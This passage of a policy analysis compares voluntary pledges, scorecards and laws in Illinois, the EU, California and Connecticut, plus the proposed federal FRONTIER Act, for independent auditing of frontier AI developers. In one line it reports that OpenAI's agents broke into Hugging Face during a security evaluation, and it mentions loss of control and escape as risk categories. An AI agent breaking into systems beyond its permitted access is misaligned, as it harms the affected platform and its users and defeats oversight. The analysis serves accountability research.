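Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. The commitments on external assessment were much weaker. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped to assess their models and their compliance, which a company could do by saying that no outsiders were involved.

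METR's 2025 survey of published frameworks found 12, all from signers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies published afterwards. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so within about ten days of the Paris deadline. That timing suggests the pledge had an effect, because companies acting for their own reasons would probably have published at different times over the year.

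The other eight, including Mistral and all three Chinese developers, were missing from the survey. Naver and G42 did publish frameworks, so being based outside the United States and Europe does not fully explain the absences. Z.ai, which later released the poorly safeguarded GLM-5.3, had apparently not published a framework by the time of the survey.

Some companies published documents that fell short of their commitments. In February 2025, for example, xAI issued a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

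The hardest disputes were over vaguer promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitment to transparency. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model and let companies withhold sensitive commercial information when disclosure would do disproportionate harm, so there was no clear way to determine whether Google had broken them.

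### Public scorecards

Scorecards put pressure on companies by making broken promises easier to notice. In the example above, if a scorecard raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of breaking the promise would rise from $1 million to $3 million, which would be enough to change the developer's decision.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged only about half of the available points, although OpenAI got 83%. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%.

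The low score for security shows the main limitation of the method. Scorecards based on public documents measure disclosure, which is valuable but not the same as safety. A company may guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, or publish a good policy and not follow it. An audit could supply the missing evidence if some of the results become public.

It is also unclear how much companies care about their scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index, and the best grade in both 2025 editions was a C+. When even the leader has a mediocre grade, a customer has little reason to switch. Grades probably matter more to a company that scores well below its direct competitors or is trying to recruit researchers who care about safety. They would matter very little to a laboratory that sells nothing and has no trouble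 hiring.

### Wording a pledge so that outsiders can check it

On 1 January 2027, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, because the published commitments do not require a company to name the firm. The table suggests wording for a stronger pledge, with example dates.

| Question | The accord | Wording that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the auditor? | An independent "auditor or evaluator" | Within a week of signing the contract, the company publishes the auditor's name, qualifications and other business with the company |
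| What is the standard? | Minimum internal standards, due after the auditor is hired | The company publishes the standard before work begins |
| What does the audit cover? | Controls around "critical areas" | The auditor lists the models and teams it examined, including models for internal use only, and what it left out |
| When does it finish? | No date | By 30 June 2027, and every year after that |
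| Who sees the result? | A committee of the board | The auditor publishes its own summary within 30 days and gives the full report to a named government body |
| What if the company misses a date? | No provision | Within two weeks, the company publishes the reason and a new date |

The auditor should write the public summary because a company that writes its own can quote only the favourable parts. Desai similarly wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings. Giving the full report to a government body lets someone outside the company read the details without revealing them to attackers or competitors.

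It also matters who tracks whether companies meet their deadlines. According to Faisal, the companies and the task force will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This is convenient, but the Forum is an industry body and has little reason to embarrass the companies it represents. A university or non-profit could keep a public list of who had met each deadline, which with wording like this would take only a few days' work a year.

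Every added detail gives a company another reason not to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon declined even the short version. If negotiators can win only two additions, the best are probably the auditor's name and a date by which the auditor must publish a summary. Naming the auditor is almost no burden for a developer. A publication deadline is riskier for the developer, because the summary may contain bad news, but without one an outsider could confirm that a company had hired an auditor and never learn whether the auditor had finished.

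## Requiring audits by law

A law can require audits even of developers that would never pledge to have them. Legislators have to decide which developers need an audit, what standard applies, who conducts the audit and how often, what the auditor may see, who reads the report, and what the penalty is for a breach. They have made quite different choices, some of which would let a developer comply with very little scrutiny.

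Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act closely follows the laws in California and New York, and that the audit is its most notable addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

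### The Illinois timetable

From 1 January 2027, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

From then on, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If an auditor starts in January 2028 and takes nine months, and the developer then uses all 30 days it has to publish, the public will see the first report in about November 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the law.

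When a company releases several models a year, a yearly schedule is less of a problem for an audit of its procedures than for a test of one model, because the procedures change more slowly than the models.

### Checking a company against its own promises

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The same section requires a report with each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not have to cover other duties, such as reporting safety incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, because they are in different sections.

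"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition excludes emotional dependence on AI, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

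The Act does not specify how safe a model has to be. Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that completes more than 10% of the steps in a weapons-related test, while developer B sets its limit at 60%. Each then releases a model that completes 40%. A's auditor must report a material deviation and B's can report full compliance, even though the two models are equally dangerous on that test.

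This arrangement encourages developers to make modest promises. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. A developer can also change its framework during the year, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If B's next model completes 70% of the steps, B could raise its limit to 80%, although outsiders would at least see the change.

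There are still good reasons to start this way. Most tests have no agreed safe score, and a number written into law in 2026 could be outdated by 2028. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, which outsiders struggled to do for the Seoul commitments. Developers must also explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, so better standards could gradually make the frameworks stricter without a new law.

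### Independence and access

Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Illinois does not license auditors, so in practice each developer decides whether a firm qualifies, at least until the attorney general objects.

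These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns, but they do much less about an auditor that wants the same contract next year. A firm that earns $1 million a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for five years has $5 million at stake when it decides how to word an unwelcome finding. The Act does not limit how long an auditor can serve one developer. It also does not expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, though a court could read "financial interest" to include them.

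Testing also takes computing power, and the developer is often the cheapest source. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR investigated using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Free credits do not make the findings wrong, but an auditor who needs them depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to supply a set amount of computing power for every audit.

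SB 315 gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These precautions lower the risk of a leak (X in the earlier inequality) but slow the audit.

It is less clear whether "materials" includes people and models. If it covers only documents, an Illinois auditor would have no right to interview engineers or query a model, though even an AAL-1 audit includes both. A developer could allow both anyway, but a legislator copying the Act should name both kinds of access.

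### Who reads the report

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material deviations and how to avoid them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must describe the auditor's method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

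Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. This is a large improvement on the White House accord, under which the auditor's findings may never be shared outside a board committee.

However, the developer writes the summary and makes the redactions. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but they too are entitled only to a redacted version, so they may have to trust the developer's claim that a missing passage contained a trade secret and not an embarrassing finding. Giving officials a right to the full report would solve this at little risk, since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports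 held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

### The European Union's external evaluations

In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own procedures. The comparable EU duty concerns what a model can do, so it calls for outside evaluations rather than audits in the full sense.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but does not require outsiders to do it. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

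The chapter also exempts developers from using external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This is sensible for minor updates, though it relies heavily on the developer's own comparison. The second is when the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The chapter's example of a reasonable search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain itself to the Commission's AI Office.

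The exemption for failed searches is fair to a small company that can't find an auditor with time to help. But it gives a reluctant developer a reason to search badly. The developer could offer a low fee or an impossible schedule, wait four weeks and report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could discourage this by publishing the terms of each unsuccessful call for auditors.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that does not must show this by other adequate means. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta therefore has no direct duty to hire external evaluators, but it must persuade the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

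The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act itself. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

These enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, a separate category, but appears to have left the August date for general-purpose models unchanged. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer over external evaluation so far, but the powers are so new that this is little evidence of how strict it will be.

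### The FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two layers of outside checks. In wording close to that of SB 315, it would require large developers to have their compliance with their own frameworks audited every year. Auditors would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developer B in the earlier example might not be able to choose such a high limit.

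The bill defines "large" differently from the states. A developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that sells nothing would still not count as large. A "very large" developer would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI companies. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first.

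That is closer to an external standard of safety than anything in SB 315, but it would be very hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The model passes if the IVO puts the chance of disaster at 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the IVO puts it at 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 3% chance, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

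The bill does more than SB 315 to counter an auditor's wish to please its client. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would lose more by staying silent than by annoying a customer. But it might protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

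An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

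Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI after the Hugging Face incident. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

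### Overriding state laws

The bill would also bar states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Earlier attempts at a federal override went further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts that proposal with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that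 the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The case for an override is that companies should not have to follow a different set of rules in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to an emerging patchwork. So far, the three states use nearly the same definitions, so a developer can probably write one framework for all of them. The case for an override will become stronger if other states require audits with different standards or deadlines.

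The more immediate concern is a gap between state and federal audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, compliance audits would begin a year after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027 and its override of state audit duties applied at once, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would disappear, and the federal ones would not begin until July 2028. IVO assessments would not start until about July 2029, because the government would have six months to write the licensing rules, might need another six to license the first IVO, and would then have to give developers a further year. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping state audit duties in force until the federal ones take effect.

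Illinois already has a way to avoid duplication without a federal override. SB 315 requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead of the state's requirements. To qualify, a federal document must have equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal requirements, any failure to meet them counts as a breach of Illinois law.

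The White House accord would not qualify, because it has no incident-reporting rules. A detailed federal guidance document might qualify, and it would then be enforceable in Illinois against any developer that chose it, even if no federal agency could punish a breach. The clause covers only federal rules, so an external evaluation under the EU code would not count.

### What a breach costs

Under SB 315, a developer that skips the audit, publishes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

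The table compares these maximums with annual revenue. The first row uses the minimum revenue for a large frontier developer under the state laws, the second uses an illustrative figure, and the third uses Meta's reported revenue for 2024.

| Annual revenue | SB 315, first violation | SB 315, later violation | FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 73% | €15 million (slightly over 3%) |
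| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3.65% | 3% ($300 million) |
| $164.5 billion | 0.0006% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 3% ($4.9 billion) |

A fixed fine is hardest on the smallest companies it covers and has almost no effect on the largest. Meta, for example, took in $1 million in revenue roughly every three minutes in 2024. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company.

In the earlier worked example, an AAL-2 audit cost the developer $1.8 million more than the developer gained from it. A $1 million fine would not close that gap even if the developer were certain to pay it, but a $3 million fine would if the chance of paying it were above 60%. However, SB 315 does not require an audit as deep as AAL-2. If a review of documents costs $800,000 in fees and staff time, the developer can avoid the fine by paying for that instead. Raising the fine would make developers more likely to hire an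 auditor, but it would not make the audit better.

A company with customers often has more to lose from bad publicity than from the fine. A developer cannot skip an audit unnoticed when everyone expects a report on its website. If a damaging or missing report costs a company 0.1% of $10 billion in sales at a 30% margin, it loses $3 million in profit, which equals the highest fine in Illinois. Bad publicity has less effect when every competitor has a similar finding, or when switching would be expensive for customers.

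An injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, is most useful against a company that treats fines as a cost of business. A developer in a close race might pay $1 million to avoid a month's delay, but it would find it much harder to ignore a judge who can hold its executives in contempt. SB 315 has no injunction clause, though it preserves remedies under other laws. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, seek injunctions.

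Orders that suspend a product can cost a developer even more. If a model brings in half of a developer's $10 billion in annual revenue, a 45-day suspension would hold up about $620 million in sales. Ordinary fines for one violation under the FRONTIER Act would total $45 million over the same period. The government would probably use such a drastic power rarely, so it is poorly suited to dealing with late paperwork or a superficial audit.

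### Too few auditors

A legal duty can create demand much faster than anyone can train auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that there were a few hundred full-time specialists, and the number has probably grown since. As a rough calculation, if ten large developers each need an audit every year, and a moderately deep audit occupies ten people for six months, the audits take 50 person-years annually. If developers also need external evaluations of 30 models a year under the EU code, and testing each of the four named risks takes three people a month, those evaluations require another 30 person-years.

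A workforce of that size could barely supply 80 person-years. Many of the specialists work for government institutes, and some could not audit a particular developer because they used to work there. Demand would also be uneven, since every developer that already qualifies in Illinois has the same starting date. The workforce would be too small for AAL-3 audits, or for 30 developers instead of ten.

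A developer that cannot book a specialist by the deadline will probably hire a general auditing firm, which can check that the right documents exist but may not notice that a test was too easy. SB 315's competence requirement may not prevent this, because a firm can meet the part about technical expertise by having contracted with suitable experts. The general firm's report satisfies the law and costs less than a specialist's. Other developers then have less reason to pay for a specialist, and specialist firms have less money to hire and train people, so superficial audits could continue even after the shortage of specialists ends.

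The three schemes handle a shortage of auditors differently. The EU code excuses a developer that has searched for an evaluator and failed to find one, which avoids bad evaluations but leaves that developer without one. The FRONTIER Act would not require IVO assessments until a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. This makes the requirement depend on the supply of IVOs, but a single IVO could trigger it for every very large developer and then be too busy to assess most of them. The bill would also let IVOs subcontract specialist work and have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress each year on the IVO market. Illinois made no allowance for a shortage.

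Legislators could improve an audit requirement by scheduling when deeper audits become mandatory. For example, the law might require an AAL-1 audit of all covered developers in the first year and an AAL-2 audit of the leading developers two years later. Auditing firms could then plan their hiring, and everyone would know in advance when a superficial review would no longer be enough. If a developer still could not find an auditor, the regulator could grant a short extension and publish the reason.

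### California's rules for auditors

California has chosen to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, said California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so. His office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment.

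SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. IVOs may charge market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but their employers would benefit from easy criteria.

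No developer has to use an approved IVO, and legislators dropped an earlier clause that would have offered legal protection to those that did. The law could still help buyers and insurers tell a competent auditor from a poor one. In Illinois, a developer might also cite Californian approval as evidence that its auditor is competent. But the criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so California will probably not have approved anyone in time for the first round of audits.

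The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That would include a check of compliance with California's own frontier law, but might exclude an audit conducted only for Illinois.

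AB 1405 includes several independence rules that Illinois lacks. Auditors may not assess systems they helped build, and a firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a role closely connected with the audit. Auditors also may not negotiate a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft banned them from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that ban. Auditors must report what the audit did not cover and any gaps in their access, which would help expose a superficial review.

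To register, auditors submit their qualifications and a description of their methods. Registration does not test their competence, and the state must say prominently that it does not endorse them. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. This makes it easier for accounting firms to enter a market that needs more auditors, though those standards do not cover how to test a frontier model.

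The register's fees could also make the shortage slightly worse. Running an earlier version of the scheme would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The enacted law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If the cost is similar and 50 auditors share it equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit with a few frontier specialists might not register. The agency could base the fee on each auditor's revenue to keep such groups in the market.

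## Offering legal protection in return for an audit

Unlike a fine for skipping an audit, legal protection rewards developers for having one by lowering what they expect to pay if their models hurt someone. This raises L, the legal-protection term in the earlier inequality. A legislature can offer the protection without making audits mandatory, but people injured by an audited developer's model may then find it harder to get compensation.

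### How a developer comes to owe damages

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI model would usually sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused their loss as a result. Courts have barely begun to settle what reasonable care means for a frontier developer, and often someone else causes the harm most directly, by misusing the model. Claimants may also argue that the model is a defective product, a claim that does not always require proof of carelessness.

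Legislators can protect an audited developer in four main ways:

- Full immunity means that the developer wins even if the claimant proves it was careless.
- A cap limits how much the developer can owe.
- A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care means that the court assumes the developer was careful until the claimant shows otherwise. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any contrary evidence can overturn changes little. One that only very strong evidence can overturn changes a lot.
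- Admission as evidence lets the jury hear that the developer had a certificate and give that fact whatever weight it likes.

### What the protection is worth

Legal protection can't be worth more to a developer than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. In the earlier worked example, an accident would do $2 billion of damage, an audit would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.7%, and the developer expected to pay for only 5% of the damage. Without an audit, it therefore expected to pay $1 million. Full immunity would raise L from $0.3 million to $1 million, but the developer would still be $1.1 million better off declining the audit.

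The offer is more attractive where courts are tougher on developers. Suppose claimants have a 20% chance of winning the full $2 billion, so an unaudited developer's expected liability is $4 million. The table uses the other figures from the earlier example and a fairly strong presumption. The last column shows the developer's saving from a further precaution that would cut the chance of an accident by another 0.2 percentage points.

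| Protection for an audited developer | Claimants' chance of winning | Most they can collect | Expected payment after an audit | Net gain from the audit | Saving from the further precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $2 billion | $2.8 million | −$0.9 million | $0.8 million |
| Certificate as evidence | 18% | $2 billion | $2.5 million | −$0.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 10% | $2 billion | $1.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.4 million |
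| Cap of $500 million | 20% | $500 million | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Full immunity | 0% | Nothing | $0 | $1.9 million | $0 |

The developer accepts the audit only in the last three rows. If the further precaution costs $0.6 million, the developer skips it in exactly those rows, even though it would prevent $4 million of expected harm.

Legal protection makes the public safer if the audit it encourages reduces risk by more than the precaution it discourages would have. Without protection, this developer declines the audit but takes the precaution, leaving a 0.8% chance of an accident. With a presumption, it accepts the audit and skips the precaution, leaving a slightly lower chance of 0.7%. But if the precaution cost $1 million and cut the chance by 0.4 percentage points, a cap would leave the chance at 0.7%, compared with 0.6% with no cap and no audit.

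A verifier can limit the problem by making the precaution a condition of the certificate, but only if it has thought of that precaution. California's Senate Judiciary Committee argued in an April 2025 analysis of an immunity proposal that no certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex AI system, and that certified developers would have little reason to look beyond the checklist.

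Legislators could create a similar incentive by making the law harsher for developers without an audit. If claimants' chance of winning against an unaudited developer rose to 30%, that developer would expect to pay $6 million. An audited developer would remain under the ordinary rules and expect to pay $2.8 million, so the audit would bring a net gain of $1.1 million. The further precaution would still save the audited developer $0.8 million, so the developer would take it too. Developers would resist this version much harder because it would leave those without an audit worse off than they are now.

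### From regulatory markets to model legislation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version called "private governance" and likened it to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces this history and criticises the result.

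Supporters of these proposals think that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them do, and that statutory rules will be out of date within a year or two. A private verifier can change its tests whenever the technology changes, and if several verifiers compete, they have a reason to develop better and cheaper methods.

Hadfield's version requires developers to take part. A voluntary scheme has to give them a reason to join, and the first Californian bill based on Fathom's approach offered them legal protection. Fathom sponsored the bill and told legislators that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify as verifiers, so it stood to gain from the market the bill would create.

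### What became of SB 813

Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney rewrote as an AI bill in March 2025, the state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

The Judiciary Committee's analysis called this "near total immunity" and pointed out that it protected both the developer of a certified product and the companies using it. In one example, a company puts certified self-driving software on public streets despite noticing serious safety problems, and a pedestrian dies. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

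The bill's opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, and two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The business groups objected to vague criteria and to new bodies that might leave out industry's views. Their opposition suggests that even a very generous shield may not win over companies that dislike the rest of a scheme, although many of the firms these groups represent will never build a frontier model.

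On 1 May 2025, McNerney replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. It protected only developers, and a claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it. That is a fairly low bar, so the presumption was probably worth much less than the one in the table. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) of possible extra costs for the state's justice department and courts, and held the bill back later that month. When the bill moved again in January 2026, McNerney had removed the presumption.

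SB 813 passed both houses on 30 August 2026 and became law, but its liability shield failed. Weil wrote in an essay published on 29 July that the bill had failed.

One sentence about lawsuits remains in the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is the weakest of the four forms of protection, and it may add little to existing law because, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025, courts could already consider whether a company complied with industry standards.

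The sentence leaves some practical questions open. The Act directs a state agency to identify existing standards while it writes its criteria for verifiers, but does not specify how a court will determine which of them count. The sentence also does not require an approved verifier to conduct the audit, so a developer could argue that any auditor who followed an identified standard is good enough.

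The clause could also work against developers. A claimant could ask what the auditor found and why the company didn't fix it, or ask a company without an audit why it never had one. BSA, a software industry group that opposed the bill, complained that the clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". That expectation would help audits spread. If juries begin to treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness, California will have moved towards the harsher rule for unaudited developers described above, even though its legislators didn't vote for that rule.

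### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's scheme began in an online safety bill. According to Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a Senate amendment removed a "safe harbor program" from the bill and added a pilot for independent verification. Legislators soon replaced that pilot with a similar one in a broader bill, which became law on 19 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026).

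The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets the final rules for the pilot, which runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, the acceptable level of each, and how it will measure whether a model meets that level. A verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it.

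A company can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the lawsuit concerns a risk that the certificate covers. Verifiers can check for privacy harms too, but a company can't use the certificate in a lawsuit over privacy alone. The certificate is also inadmissible when the attorney general or a state agency takes enforcement action.

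A company loses the protection if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, misled the verifier about something material, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The last exception is especially useful because it gives the developer a reason to fix what the verifier finds. But a judge may have to decide whether the company was reckless before the jury can hear about the certificate, which would make the protection less predictable.

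The pilot has no compute or revenue threshold. Any company or individual can take part if an approved verifier agrees to assess their model, so it is open to a start-up with a small medical model as well as to OpenAI. The Act is unclear on whether a business that uses someone else's verified model can rely on the certificate.

The direct benefit to a frontier developer is tiny. Connecticut has about 1% of the US population. If it also produced 1% of the claims in the table, an audited developer would expect to pay $28,000 there, and a certificate that reduced this by a tenth would save $2,800. Judges elsewhere might admit the certificate under their ordinary rules of evidence, but the Act can't make them do so. Connecticut seems aware of the problem, since the department's evaluation of the pilot must recommend legislation for reciprocity with other states where worthwhile.

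That evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. The department must approve verifiers, and the verifiers must assess models, before anyone can rely on a certificate in court. A serious injury case often takes years, so the evaluators will probably be able to count participants but not learn whether certificates change verdicts.

### The search for a lenient verifier

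In all these schemes, as in Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. Weil argues that competition adds to the pressure to be lenient, because the developer can keep looking until it finds a verifier that will approve its model.

Legal protection increases the reward for finding a lenient verifier. Suppose a strict verifier has a 70% chance of passing a model and a lenient one has a 95% chance. In the earlier table, a presumption saves an audited developer $1.4 million compared with no protection, so choosing the lenient verifier is worth an extra $350,000. With full immunity, it is worth $700,000. In Connecticut, where verifiers propose their own definitions of acceptable risk, a developer could also look for the verifier with the loosest definition.

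Weil's main evidence is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere, so the agencies were under pressure to rate generously. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical and other goods, appears to be a counterexample, since manufacturers pay for its tests and people still trust its mark. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want rigorous tests. Much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought it, so Weil would have insurers choose and pay the verifiers.

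There are several ways to weaken the developer's influence without involving insurers.

**The state could assign the verifier** from an approved list, which would stop the developer from shopping around for a lenient one. It could hold a lottery among the verifiers with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. With only five verifiers, Connecticut might sometimes have just one suitable candidate, but the developer still wouldn't get to choose.

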